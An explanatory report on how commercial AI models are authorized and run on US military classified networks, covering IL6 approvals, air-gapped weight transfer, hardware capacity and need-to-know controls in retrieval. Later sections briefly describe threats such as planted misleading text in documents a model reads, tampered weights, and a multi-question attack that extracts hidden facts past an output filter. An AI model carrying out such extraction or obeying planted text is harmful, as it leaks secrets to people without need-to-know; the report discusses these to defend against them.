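A commercial AI service at IL6 needs two approvals before military staff can use it. DISA first decides whether the service is secure enough to hold secret information, and if so grants it a provisional authorization. Each military organisation that wants to use the service then decides whether to accept the risk for its own mission. If it does, it issues an authority to operate.

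The department ordinarily assesses outside IT services without authorizing them. DISA writes that cloud computing carries different risks, so the department's chief information officer (CIO) decided on the two steps. The first covers what all customers share, such as the building and the servers, and the second depends on what each customer uses the service for. For example, an office that tracks fuel supplies and a team that selects targets could use the same AI service under the same provisional authorization. A mistake in targeting would do far more harm, so the official responsible for the targeting team's systems might refuse to approve the service.

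### Provisional authorization

DISA grants a provisional authorization to a particular service, not to the company that offers it, so a company whose file storage is approved at IL6 still needs a separate approval for an AI assistant.

At IL4 and above, DISA will consider an AI company's service only if a customer inside the department sponsors it. The sponsor must be one of the department's components, such as the Army or a defence agency. It applies through a DISA website and later checks the assessment report against the NIST control catalogue.

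The company also hires an outside assessor, approved by FedRAMP, to test the service against the controls for its level and write a security assessment report. If FedRAMP or a civilian agency has already examined the service, DISA reuses that evidence and the assessor only has to test the department's additional requirements. DISA warns officials to read civilian approvals carefully, because a civilian agency may have accepted risks that the military should not.

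At IL4 and IL5, the same assessor inspects the data centre. At IL6, any commercial data centre needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees how the department's contractors protect classified information. The provider's staff need clearances too. DISA says the IL6 process otherwise mirrors the one for IL4 and IL5.

DISA and DCSA jointly validate the assessor's report. This check matters because the assessor is under contract with the company it assesses. DISA's own assessors then write an overall judgement of the risk, and a senior DISA official, called the authorising official, decides whether to grant permission.

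If the equipment is in one of the military's own data centres, the component's assessors instead examine the service under the department's general risk process. DISA may still grant a provisional authorization if the component wants to offer the service to others.

### Authority to operate

A provisional authorization is only a partial acceptance of risk. The military customer's own authorizing official must read the supporting documents, identify the remaining weaknesses, and decide whether the organization can accept them. If not, the customer can add its own protections or ask the provider to add them. Any protection the provider adds must be in the contract.

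The customer's security responsibilities depend on what it buys. A customer that rents bare servers must secure the operating system, applications and data. If it buys a finished application, such as an AI assistant that users open in a browser, the provider meets most of the security controls, but the customer still manages user accounts and sets the rules for the application's use.

If the CIO and DISA designate a service that many organisations want as an enterprise service, it can receive a single authority to operate that any component may rely on. Without that designation, an authority to operate signed by one component's official permits the service only within that component. A classified version of GenAI.mil would probably need the designation to spread as quickly as the unclassified portal did.

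### The contract has to come first

Defence procurement rules normally require a cloud provider to have a provisional authorization before it wins a contract. A bidder without one must show that it can get it before the award.

According to DISA, a provider that is new to classified work cannot get IL6 approval before it has a contract. DISA cannot grant the provisional authorization until DCSA has cleared the provider's facility, and DCSA clears a facility only when a classified contract requires it. The department shows that need with a form called the DD-254, which sets out the contract's security requirements.

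So the procurement rules ask for the authorization first, and the clearance rules ask for the contract first. DISA's guide leaves a few ways around the problem:

- The provider may already have another classified contract under which its service sits in a cleared facility.
- The CIO can waive the requirement to have the authorization before the award.
- The provider can build a private version of its service on government premises. It can then sign the contract first, as long as it gets the authorization before anyone uses the service operationally.

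This process favours companies that already do classified work. A large cloud company can run a new AI service in a building that DCSA cleared years ago. An AI startup would have to find a customer willing to sign a contract before the startup had an approved product, or use another company's cloud.

### An example: company A on company B's cloud

Suppose company A has an AI assistant but no data centre for secret information. Company B runs a cloud for secret data, with a provisional authorization at IL6. A installs its assistant on B's servers and offers it to the military as a finished service. An Army headquarters wants to use it to summarise secret reports.

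| Part of the service | Who answers for its security |
|---|---|
| The building, the servers, the software that separates customers, and the connection to SIPRNet | B, under its existing authorization |
| The assistant itself, including how it logs users in, stores their conversations and records their activity | A, which needs its own assessment and authorization |
| User accounts, the choice of reports to put in, and the rules for using the answers | The Army headquarters |
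| Weaknesses that remain in A's and B's services | The Army headquarters, which has to accept them or ask for changes |

A "inherits" the controls that B has already met, so A's assessor does not have to retest the locks on B's data centre. But A inherits B's failings too, so if B is slow to fix flaws in the software that separates its customers, A's assistant becomes riskier. A is also responsible to the department for B's performance, must disclose its use of B, and may lose its own authorization if B loses one.

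B's approval cannot cover the assistant because many of the controls apply to applications as well as servers. A bug in A's software could show one analyst's conversation to another even if B protected its disks perfectly.

A also needs cleared staff if its own employees will run the assistant. A could perhaps have B's cleared engineers run it instead, but they would then have to maintain a product they did not build.

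The Army headquarters must then decide on its own use of the assistant. Suppose the assessor reports that the assistant keeps every question for 90 days. Those questions could reveal the headquarters' plans, including to cleared users elsewhere who have no need to know them. The headquarters could require A to delete the questions sooner, restrict which staff may use the assistant for planning, or accept the risk.

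There are at least two other ways to run A's model at IL6 in the same cloud, and neither requires A to have a provisional authorization. B could offer the model as part of its own AI service, and B would then need the authorization. Or, if A publishes the model's weights, the headquarters could install the model on servers it rents from B. The model would then be an application under the headquarters' control, and the headquarters' authority to operate would have to cover it.

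### Keeping the approval

The provider has to keep proving that the service is secure. It scans for vulnerabilities, normally every month, and sends the results to the government. An outside assessor or an approved military team examines the service again each year. DISA passes the relevant findings to the service's military customers, whose officials use them to decide whether to continue their own approvals.

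A provider must give DISA 30 days' notice before making a significant change, meaning one likely to affect the system's security. The provider has to analyse the change beforehand and have an outside assessor test the service afterwards. If a provider makes an unapproved change that affects the risk, DISA can revoke its provisional authorization. DISA calls this an "extreme measure" and says it would first try to resolve the problem with the provider.

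This process suits software that changes occasionally, in ways engineers can describe. AI companies replace their models often, and a new model can respond differently to the same request even if the rest of the service is unchanged. DISA's guide does not say whether a new model version is a significant change. A provider might argue that it is not, because the servers, user accounts and network connections stay the same, but a cautious official might reply that the new model could be easier to trick into disclosing information.

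A change of ownership also triggers a review. DISA and the service's military customers must receive six months' notice, so that the customers have time to retrieve their data and leave. The same applies to companies further down the chain, so in the example above, a sale of company B could put company A's authorization under review.

### What this says about the May agreements

In its May announcement, the department promised "resources to deploy" the technology, but it did not say that DISA had authorised eight AI services or that any military organisation had issued an authority to operate.

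Amazon Web Services and Microsoft already had secret clouds, so their agreements could mean adding AI services to infrastructure that had already been through the process. If one of the companies still settling its contract had never held a classified contract, it could not have had IL6 approval on 1 May for a service in its own data centre. It is therefore unlikely that every company had its own authorization that day, though a company's models could already have been running inside another company's approved service.

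Contracts would help settle the matter, but they are hard to get. The Intercept had to sue for the records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

Anyone checking whether a model has permission to run at IL6 would need to find out which service contains it, whether that service has a provisional authorization, and which military organisations have approved their own use of the service. DISA's catalogue can help with the provisional authorization, but it lists services, so a model that runs inside another company's product might not appear under its maker's name.

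### Which models are in use

Approval can take months even without the extra requirements of IL6. When the unclassified portal GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon join it, Vincent reported. In June 2026 OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing.

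Grok joined on the same day. The May list includes SpaceX but not xAI, the company that developed Grok. The U.S. Department of War's *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil* names Starshield AI as the provider. Starshield is SpaceX's government services brand, so SpaceX is most likely on the list at least partly because of Grok.

An approved model may still be much less useful than its commercial version. The portal's version of ChatGPT started with only chat, files, projects and custom assistants, though the department said other features would follow. In September, an unnamed official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection through which other software can use a model, and that this made the official far less productive at work than at home.

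In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings. After a dispute over contract terms, the Trump administration had just given the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's products.

Scientific American noted that any replacement for Claude would have to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system, and that the Pentagon would have to remove Claude from each piece of software separately. An expert told the magazine that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

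The replacement was not quite finished on time:

| Date in 2026 | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| End of August | The department's original target for removing Anthropic's products |
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says about 90% of the classified work has moved and the rest should follow by the end of the month |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |
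| 11 October | Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says Anthropic's AI has "already been replaced" |

Michael's figure comes from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It sounds like an estimate, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or something else. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which relays the BBC's report in Korean, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Sankar also said that the switch had no effect on operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, because much of the switch took place in software that his company supplies.

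That software is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine intelligence and operational data. Michael said all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. If he meant Maven's classified versions, as the context suggests, OpenAI's and xAI's models were probably in classified use before they appeared on the unclassified portal.

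The inheritance rules may explain this unexpected order. Maven already ran on classified networks with its own approvals, user accounts and data connections. Adding a model to it would be a change to an existing system, while GenAI.mil needed new services for a very large number of users. Sankar said that people who build AI applications can choose among models, so Palantir's software seems designed for such changes.

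Sankar said the models now in use are those of xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. He did not say which models run at which classification level. Nemotron, for example, could be in classified use without NVIDIA having a provisional authorization, because the military or a contractor can install it on a cloud that already has one.

Anthropic's return looks unlikely for now. A district judge ruled against the company's "supply-chain risk" designation in August, but Michael said the Pentagon had used two laws and the ruling concerned only one. In late September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

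A classified GenAI.mil seems further off. On 22 September James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said the department was going to "proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). He gave no dates. As of mid-October the department did not appear to have announced a launch on any of these networks, each of which would need its own approvals.

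A shortage of computing power may also hold the plan back. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said, "We don't have the capacity." He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each task. The shortage could be worse on classified networks, where the department cannot simply borrow spare machines from a commercial cloud.

### Attempts to speed up approval

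The department has been trying to shorten its approval process since before the May agreements. In 2025 its CIO's office began a "Software Fast Track" programme, which relies more on outside assessments and on information from suppliers about what their software contains. That September the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace periodic reviews and paperwork with continuous automated checks. It also encourages military organisations to reuse one another's assessments.

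Reuse could help AI services a great deal. If ten commands want the same assistant, their officials could share most of the evidence and concentrate on how their own staff will use it. But DISA's guide already told officials to rely on the provisional authorization where possible, so the reform will save time only if they trust other people's assessments more than before.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It made this a main criterion for buying models.

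The target is more realistic for a company that already has an approved service, because it may only need to replace one model with another. A newcomer has to find a sponsor, win a contract, get its facility and staff cleared, and pass an assessment. A month would hardly be enough for any one of these steps.

Even an established provider could have trouble meeting the 30-day target if DISA treats a new model as a significant change. If the provider gave the required notice on the day of the public release, the notice period would take up all 30 days, and an outside assessor would still have to test the service afterwards. To meet the target, the provider would have to tell DISA about the model, and preferably let the assessor start work, before the public knew the model existed.

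## How does a frontier model run on a network with no internet?

A language model can produce text without the internet. After training, it consists of a set of files, most of which hold its weights, and a program that uses those weights to generate text one piece at a time. Anyone with the files, the program and enough computing power can run the model on a network with no internet connection. Commercial assistants need the internet only because the model is in the company's data centre and the user is somewhere else.

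A company or the department puts a model on a classified network by copying the model's files into an enclave and running it on machines there. This can be quick once the service has its approvals. It is harder to find enough machines for everyone who wants to use the model.

### Carrying the weights in

Engineers start on an unclassified network, where they gather everything the model will need, including its weights, its settings, the software that runs it and any smaller models that support it. The package has to be complete because nobody can download a missing piece later.

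Ordinary installation instructions often depend on an internet connection. NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4*, a guide to running an open-weight model from the startup Thinking Machines, calls for an access token for Hugging Face, the public website that hosts the weights. An isolated site would need its own copy of the files and would have to change the setup to use it.

The engineers then check the package. They can compute a hash for each file, a short string of characters that depends on every bit in the file, and staff inside the enclave can compute it again after the transfer. If even one weight has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. A matching hash shows that the file arrived intact, but not that the model was safe to begin with. Engineers also scan the software for malicious code. They have reason to prefer file formats that hold only numbers, because some older weight formats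 can run code when opened.

Staff can carry the package into the facility on a disk or send it through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that moves checked data between networks of different classification. The weights of a commercial model are normally unclassified, so they move from a lower level to a higher one, which is easier because no secrets leave. Anything sent the other way, such as an error report for the model's maker, needs a review to make sure it contains nothing classified.

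Cloud companies say little about how model weights get onto classified networks. AWS's description of its Secret Cloud covers the dedicated lines that connect customers to it, but not how weights are brought in. Practice probably varies, since Vincent reports that suppliers and deployment methods differ between the Pentagon's classified and unclassified systems.

### How much hardware a model needs

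Inside the enclave, software loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised processors that do the model's arithmetic. All the weights should fit in this memory, because reading them from a disk for every word would be too slow.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each parameter takes up 8 bits, or one byte, the weights come to about 400 gigabytes (GB).

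The model's weights take up 400 GB. An accelerator such as NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs at least three. A link that carries one gigabit per second would transfer the weights, which are 3,200 gigabits, in about 53 minutes.

Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which they call quantization. It usually costs some quality.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 141 GB accelerators needed for the weights alone | Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second |
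|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 800 GB | 6 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 8 | 400 GB | 3 | 53 minutes |
| 4 | 200 GB | 2 | 27 minutes |

These are minimums, because the model also needs working memory. It processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps separate intermediate results for every token in each conversation. At 8 bits, three accelerators would have only 23 GB left for these results, while a server with eight would have 728 GB. The weights in NVIDIA's Inkling guide take up about 592 GB even at 4 bits. Five 141 GB accelerators could hold them, but NVIDIA's setups use eight of its newer ones.

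Arcee's model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, a design called a "mixture of experts". This greatly reduces the computation it needs, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need a different 13 billion.

### From question to answer

A program called a serving engine queues users' requests, runs the model and returns the text. NVIDIA, for example, offers a single "inference container" that does this for any model it supports. A container packages a program with the other software it needs, which is useful on a network where nobody can download missing software.

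To an analyst, the model looks much like a commercial chatbot. The analyst opens a web page on SIPRNet, logs in and types a question. The question goes to a server in the enclave, and the answer comes back the same way. Other programs on the network can send requests to the model if the operator provides an API and the firewalls allow it.

### Connecting the model to classified documents

A commercial model has learned nothing from last night's secret reports. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Suppose an analyst wants to know which ships left a certain port this week:

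1. Before anyone asks, software splits the available reports into short passages. A smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores these lists in an index.
2. The analyst asks the question, and the smaller model turns it into numbers too. The software looks for the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The software removes any passage that the analyst is not allowed to read.
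4. It puts the remaining passages in the prompt along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer, ideally with a reference to the report behind each statement.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. If someone adds a report to the index in the morning, the model can use it that afternoon, and if someone withdraws the report, later searches will not find it. But the answer depends on what the search finds. If the key report gives a ship's hull number but not its name, the software may miss the report, and the analyst may get a confident answer that omits the ship.

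The department could instead train the model further on classified documents, which engineers call fine-tuning. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), organisations can do this with open-weight models on their own data and infrastructure. Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts that only some users may see, because the model might repeat a secret report to anyone who asks, and the report would be hard to remove from its weights. The department would probably have to classify the tuned weights as well. Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a skill, such as writing in the format of an intelligence summary.

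### What the model loses

To update the model, engineers repeat the whole transfer. They can load the new version beside the old one, test it, move users to it and keep the old version as a fallback. Running both versions at once requires extra accelerators.

A model in an enclave also lacks several things that users of commercial assistants take for granted.

A model on a network with no internet cannot search the web. If an analyst asks who holds a foreign minister's post that changed hands last week, the model may name the previous minister, because its training data ends before the change. The department could copy news articles onto the network and let the model retrieve them, but somebody would have to choose the articles and keep them up to date.

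The maker also cannot monitor the model from its own offices for misuse and faults, as AI companies normally do with their commercial services. In an enclave, only people with the right clearance and access can see what users ask and how the model answers, so the company's other engineers might never learn that the model keeps misreading a certain kind of report.

Patches also arrive late. If the maker discovers that a certain phrase gets past the model's safeguards, it might block the phrase in its commercial service the same day, but the classified copy stays vulnerable until the fix has been checked and transferred.

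One practical advantage of isolation is that the model changes only when somebody brings in a new version. A military organisation that has tested its own copy can expect to keep using the same model until then, whereas a commercial assistant may behave differently from one week to the next.

### Why capacity matters more than the transfer

A shortage of accelerators affects users every day because every request runs on them. An hour's delay in transferring the weights hardly matters if the model then runs for months, since each version crosses the network boundary only once.

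In a small benchmark, the software engineer zhujun98 ran a 120-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron on a single B200 accelerator and increased the number of simultaneous requests.

| Simultaneous requests | Typical time for a complete answer | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 seconds | 589 tokens per second |
| 16 | 2.4 seconds | 1,725 tokens per second |
| 64 | 4.1 seconds | 4,000 tokens per second |

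Sharing an accelerator is efficient because total output rises much faster than waiting time. But this gain has a limit, and the test was easy because the prompts averaged only about 350 tokens and the answers 256. A prompt containing several retrieved reports could easily run to 10,000 tokens, and the accelerator has to process them all before it can start answering.

Suppose a classified service has 100,000 users and 2% of them are waiting for an answer at a busy moment. Those 2,000 simultaneous requests would need 32 accelerators, each handling 64 requests. Longer prompts and a larger model would raise that number several times over. Agents would raise it further, because an agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task and can keep working while its user does something else. Harper reports that department staff had already built 100,000 agents on the unclassified GenAI.mil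 by the spring of 2026.

Users may also mistake a shortage of capacity for a fault in the model. Emil Michael said that Maven Smart System users found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. Grok may be a faster model, or it may have had better hardware or fewer users.

Buying more machines for a classified network takes time. Amazon says the defence company Northrop Grumman would have needed months to buy the hardware to run one secret project on its own premises. Northrop instead became the first customer of AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, a service that Amazon opened in June 2026. Contractors can use it to run secret work, including generative AI, on AWS machines approved at IL6. They connect from their secure facilities over private lines, and Amazon says it can set up a new environment in days. The service is separate from the May agreements.

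Amazon announced a second secret region in June 2025, partly for AI work, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). It has since promised to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the government, with a goal of 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) quotes an Amazon executive who said the money would go to the GovCloud, secret and top secret regions, but he did not say how much each would get. If most of the new machines go to GovCloud, which holds unclassified data, they will add little capacity for users on SIPRNet.

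### What each company supplies

The department has not published what each of the eight companies will provide. Their businesses suggest the following roles.

| Company | Likely main role | What else it has |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud host | Its own models and AI chips |
| Microsoft | Cloud host | Its own models |
| Oracle | Cloud host | |
| Google | Proprietary models (Gemini) | A cloud, open-weight models and AI chips |
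| OpenAI | Proprietary models (the GPT series) | Open-weight models (gpt-oss) |
| SpaceX | Proprietary models (Grok) | Data centres that it rents to other companies |
| Reflection | Open-weight models (Beam) | |
| NVIDIA | Chips | Open-weight models (Nemotron) and software to run models |

Some of these companies could fill several roles. Microsoft is an obvious host for other companies' models, but it also presented its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026 (Microsoft AI, 2026). SpaceX counts as a model maker because it "now includes xAI", according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Pete Hegseth (Warren, 2026).

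Google could host its own models, but not in its ordinary cloud. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists approvals up to IL5 and explains that Google uses software, rather than separate data centres, to keep government work apart. That would not satisfy IL6, which requires dedicated hardware. Google also sells a version of its cloud that customers can run without an internet connection, which would be better suited to running Gemini on a classified network.

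The department wanted to avoid relying on one supplier, but the eight companies on its list are less independent of one another than they appear. NVIDIA has invested in Reflection, which used 10,500 NVIDIA accelerators to train its first model and ran other parts of the training on Google's and Amazon's clouds. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that Reflection has also agreed to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion for computing power. The department could replace Grok with Gemini fairly easily, but a shortage of NVIDIA's chips would probably affect most of the companies on the list.

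### Two routes onto the network

A proprietary model normally stays under its maker's control. The maker runs it in its own secret cloud or in a partner's, and the department uses it as a service. With an open-weight model, the department or one of its contractors can install a copy and run it without the maker.

| | Proprietary model as a service | Open-weight model run by the department |
|---|---|---|
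| Who controls the weights | The maker or its cloud partner | The department |
| Who installs new versions | The maker's or partner's cleared staff | The department's staff or a contractor |
| Who monitors the model | The maker's cleared staff, as far as the contract allows, and the department | The department |
| Whether the department can retrain it | Only if the maker offers this | Yes, if the licence allows it |
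| What happens if the two sides fall out | The department may lose the model | The department keeps its copy |

The main argument for using proprietary models is capability. Forlini writes that open models trail them in many cases. The maker's engineers also know how to run their model well, and the department does not have to hire its own staff to do that work.

Open-weight models give the department more control, which the dispute with Anthropic has made more attractive. A company that publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence cannot take them back, watch how the military uses them or add conditions later. This also means that no outside company can notice misuse, and the department may have to find and fix any faults in the model alone.

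The two routes can overlap. A cloud company might offer an open-weight model as a finished service and have its own staff maintain it. The department would then give up some control in return for less work, but it could still move the model to another host.

### Reflection's first model

Reflection had no model to offer when it joined the May agreements. In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth why the department had chosen a company that had "yet to publicly release any AI model".

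Reflection has since released an open-weight model, Beam, introducing it on 5 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 16 October. According to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026), the release includes quantized versions, ready-made settings for several serving engines and templates for fine-tuning. All of these would help a team installing the model on an isolated network. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify Beam, with few conditions.

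Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights would need at least four 141 GB accelerators and would take about 67 minutes to transfer over a 1 gigabit-per-second link.

Beam's main selling point is that it finishes tasks with fewer tokens, which could be useful where computing capacity is short. Reflection trained it to do this by penalising unnecessary tokens. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, explains the economics with two hypothetical models, one of which needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug and the other 10,000. A commercial customer would compare their prices. In an enclave with a fixed number of accelerators, the model that uses fewer tokens could fix up to three times as many bugs on the same machines, if both models needed the same computing power per token.

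Reflection says Beam is three to four times as efficient as rival open models from Western companies. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also said early signs suggested that Beam was unusually token-efficient. However, Reflection's comparison chart doesn't include DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for efficient models.

Beam is not a frontier model. In Reflection's own tests, it scores about the same as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that already had a successor. Reflection plans a larger model for early 2027, according to a report that FutureSearch cites. The company took five months after the announcement to publish anything the department could install, and a model the department could call "frontier" may take longer. There is no public sign yet that Beam is running on a classified network.

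### Earlier classified deployments

Commercial clouds cut off from the internet are older than the models that now run in them. Amazon dates its first top secret region to 2014 and describes it as the first commercial cloud for classified work with no connection to outside networks. Several language models reached classified networks in different ways before the May agreements.

In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that, after 18 months of work, it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files that users gave it but did not learn from them. The deployment showed that a proprietary frontier model of its day could run in a partner's cloud without the internet.

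Claude reached government users through two other companies, Palantir and Amazon. In November 2024 the three companies announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's cloud in an environment approved at IL6. Palantir connected Claude to users' data, which is probably one reason it spread quickly.

The Army has its own assistant, CamoGPT, which has no access to the web but can process secret information on SIPRNet, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a special operations advocacy group. The group adds that the Army was expected in January 2026 to keep using CamoGPT alongside the new commercial tools. One defence official rated CamoGPT above the early GenAI.mil for security and range of applications. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a modest model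 with the right connections can be more useful than a stronger one without them.

### How OpenAI describes its deployment

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work in late February 2026, two months before the department's joint announcement. The company describes the setup in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, not for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those in a vehicle or a drone. OpenAI says this is because a model on such a device could end up controlling an autonomous weapon. Users therefore need a working connection to the data centre. A ship that lost its connection would have no model to use unless it carried an open-weight model on a server aboard.

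OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the protective systems around the model. These include classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of forbidden use. OpenAI says it will run and update the classifiers itself and is not giving the department models without safety training. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

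On this account, the deployment restores some of the monitoring that isolation normally removes. OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data from the unclassified portal would stay in the government's environment and would not be used to train its public models. For classified work, it also promises to check from inside the enclave that its usage limits are being followed.

How well this works depends on details that OpenAI does not give, such as whether its cleared staff can read whole conversations or see only a count of blocked requests. OpenAI also does not say how long an updated classifier takes to reach the classified network. If the update has to go through the same checks as a new model, the safety stack could lag weeks behind the commercial version.

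The description predates the May agreements, and the terms may have changed since. Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's contract language was the same on 1 May as on 28 February, and requested a reply by 20 July.

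## What security problems does a model bring into a classified network?

Isolation protects a classified network from people outside it. A hacker on the internet cannot send questions to a model on SIPRNet, and the model has no open route to a website where it could post secrets. But most of the problems a model brings would exist even if the network were perfectly isolated.

| Threat | What isolation does about it |
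|---|---|
| A stranger questions the model over the internet | Removes the threat while the boundary holds |
| The model sends data to an outside website | Largely removes the threat |
| A user sees material that they have no need to know | Nothing |
| The model combines harmless facts into a secret | Nothing |
| Someone plants misleading text in a document that the model reads | Little, because outside documents still enter the network |
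| Someone alters the model's weights before the transfer | Makes the alteration harder to exploit |
| An agent makes a harmful change | Limits how far the damage spreads |

The boundary also needs maintenance. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads DISA and the department's cyber defence command, said in September 2026 that the military had deferred maintenance of its networks for three decades "to our potential peril", according to Lawrence (2026) in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, he said, but attackers can now use AI to chain several minor ones together. He also said that zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can use before a fix exists, had increased tenfold. Stanton was speaking about the department's networks in general, but isolated ones could be slower to repair because staff have to bring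 in every patch from outside.

One official response is "zero trust", in which systems check every request, even one from inside the network. In March the Air Force (2026) issued a memo to bring zero trust to its systems for compartmented intelligence, on orders from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Language models make it more important because many of their security problems begin when a legitimate user asks an ordinary question.

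### Need-to-know

To read a secret file, an analyst normally has to find and open it, and the file system checks whether they have permission. An AI assistant with retrieval searches many data stores at once, often through an account that can read all of them. The software then has to apply each user's permissions to the results.

Suppose Ana tracks a foreign navy and Ben plans supply flights. Both have secret clearances and work on SIPRNet, which holds three secret documents about the same port.

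| Document | May Ana read it? | May Ben read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weekly summary of activity at the port | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Report on a submarine under repair there | Yes | No |
| 3. Schedule of supply flights near the port | No | Yes |

Ana and Ben both ask the assistant what is happening at the port this week, and all three documents are relevant. Ana's answer should draw on documents 1 and 2, and Ben's on 1 and 3. If the software checks only that they have secret clearances, each gets an answer based on all three. Ana might not notice that one sentence came from a schedule she isn't allowed to see. An auditor who looked only at which files she had opened would not notice either, because she never opened the schedule.

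The earlier the software checks permissions, the better. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. In one of them, by Namboothiri, software used a common design that fetched the best-matching passages before checking permissions, and it exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The forbidden passages have already left the database by the time of the check, so a bug or a careless log entry can reveal them.

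It is safer to have the database search only the passages the user may read. Budigi and Sirigiri, also in the survey, enforced permissions inside the database and cut leaks from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The two starting leak rates are so far apart that the studies must have measured quite different conditions, but both support checking permissions early.

Checking the finished answer gives much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It stopped the model from copying long passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a small open-weight model. A filter that looks for matching words misses secrets that the model paraphrases.

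A language model is also a poor choice for the permission check. *ARBITER* (2025) describes an AI filter that judges whether a user's role allows access, and the filter was right 85% of the time. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94, according to the survey. A model can help find the relevant report, but ordinary database rules should determine who may read it.

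Those rules depend on accurate labels. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites work by Thornton in which a retrieval system's defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong. Links between documents create another gap. If the port summary links to the flight schedule, software that follows the link for Ana has to check her permissions again. The survey describes one system, Retrieval Pivot, that repeats this check at every step.

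The software must also account for who will receive the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone involved in an interaction must have permission to see everything the model uses for it. If Ana asks the assistant to draft a message to Ben, it should use only document 1, even though she may read document 2.

Permission checks will matter even more if the Air Force succeeds with multi-level security. A multi-level system holds information at several classification levels and shows each user only what they may see, as Collins (2026) explains in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*. A commander could then ask a question once instead of repeating it on three networks. But a faulty permission check could also expose top secret files that a fault on SIPRNet cannot expose today because they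 are only on JWICS.

Collins cites Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions, a technology company. Wilcom recommends a single search index with strict filtering by each document's attributes, instead of separate data stores that would deprive the model of context. He also recommends keeping the model and its prompts inside the enclave.

### Training on classified data

Need-to-know is harder to enforce once a model has been trained on classified documents. With retrieval, a user's permissions determine which documents go into the prompt. Training mixes every document into the same weights, and no software can switch off what the model learned from one document when a user without access to it logs in.

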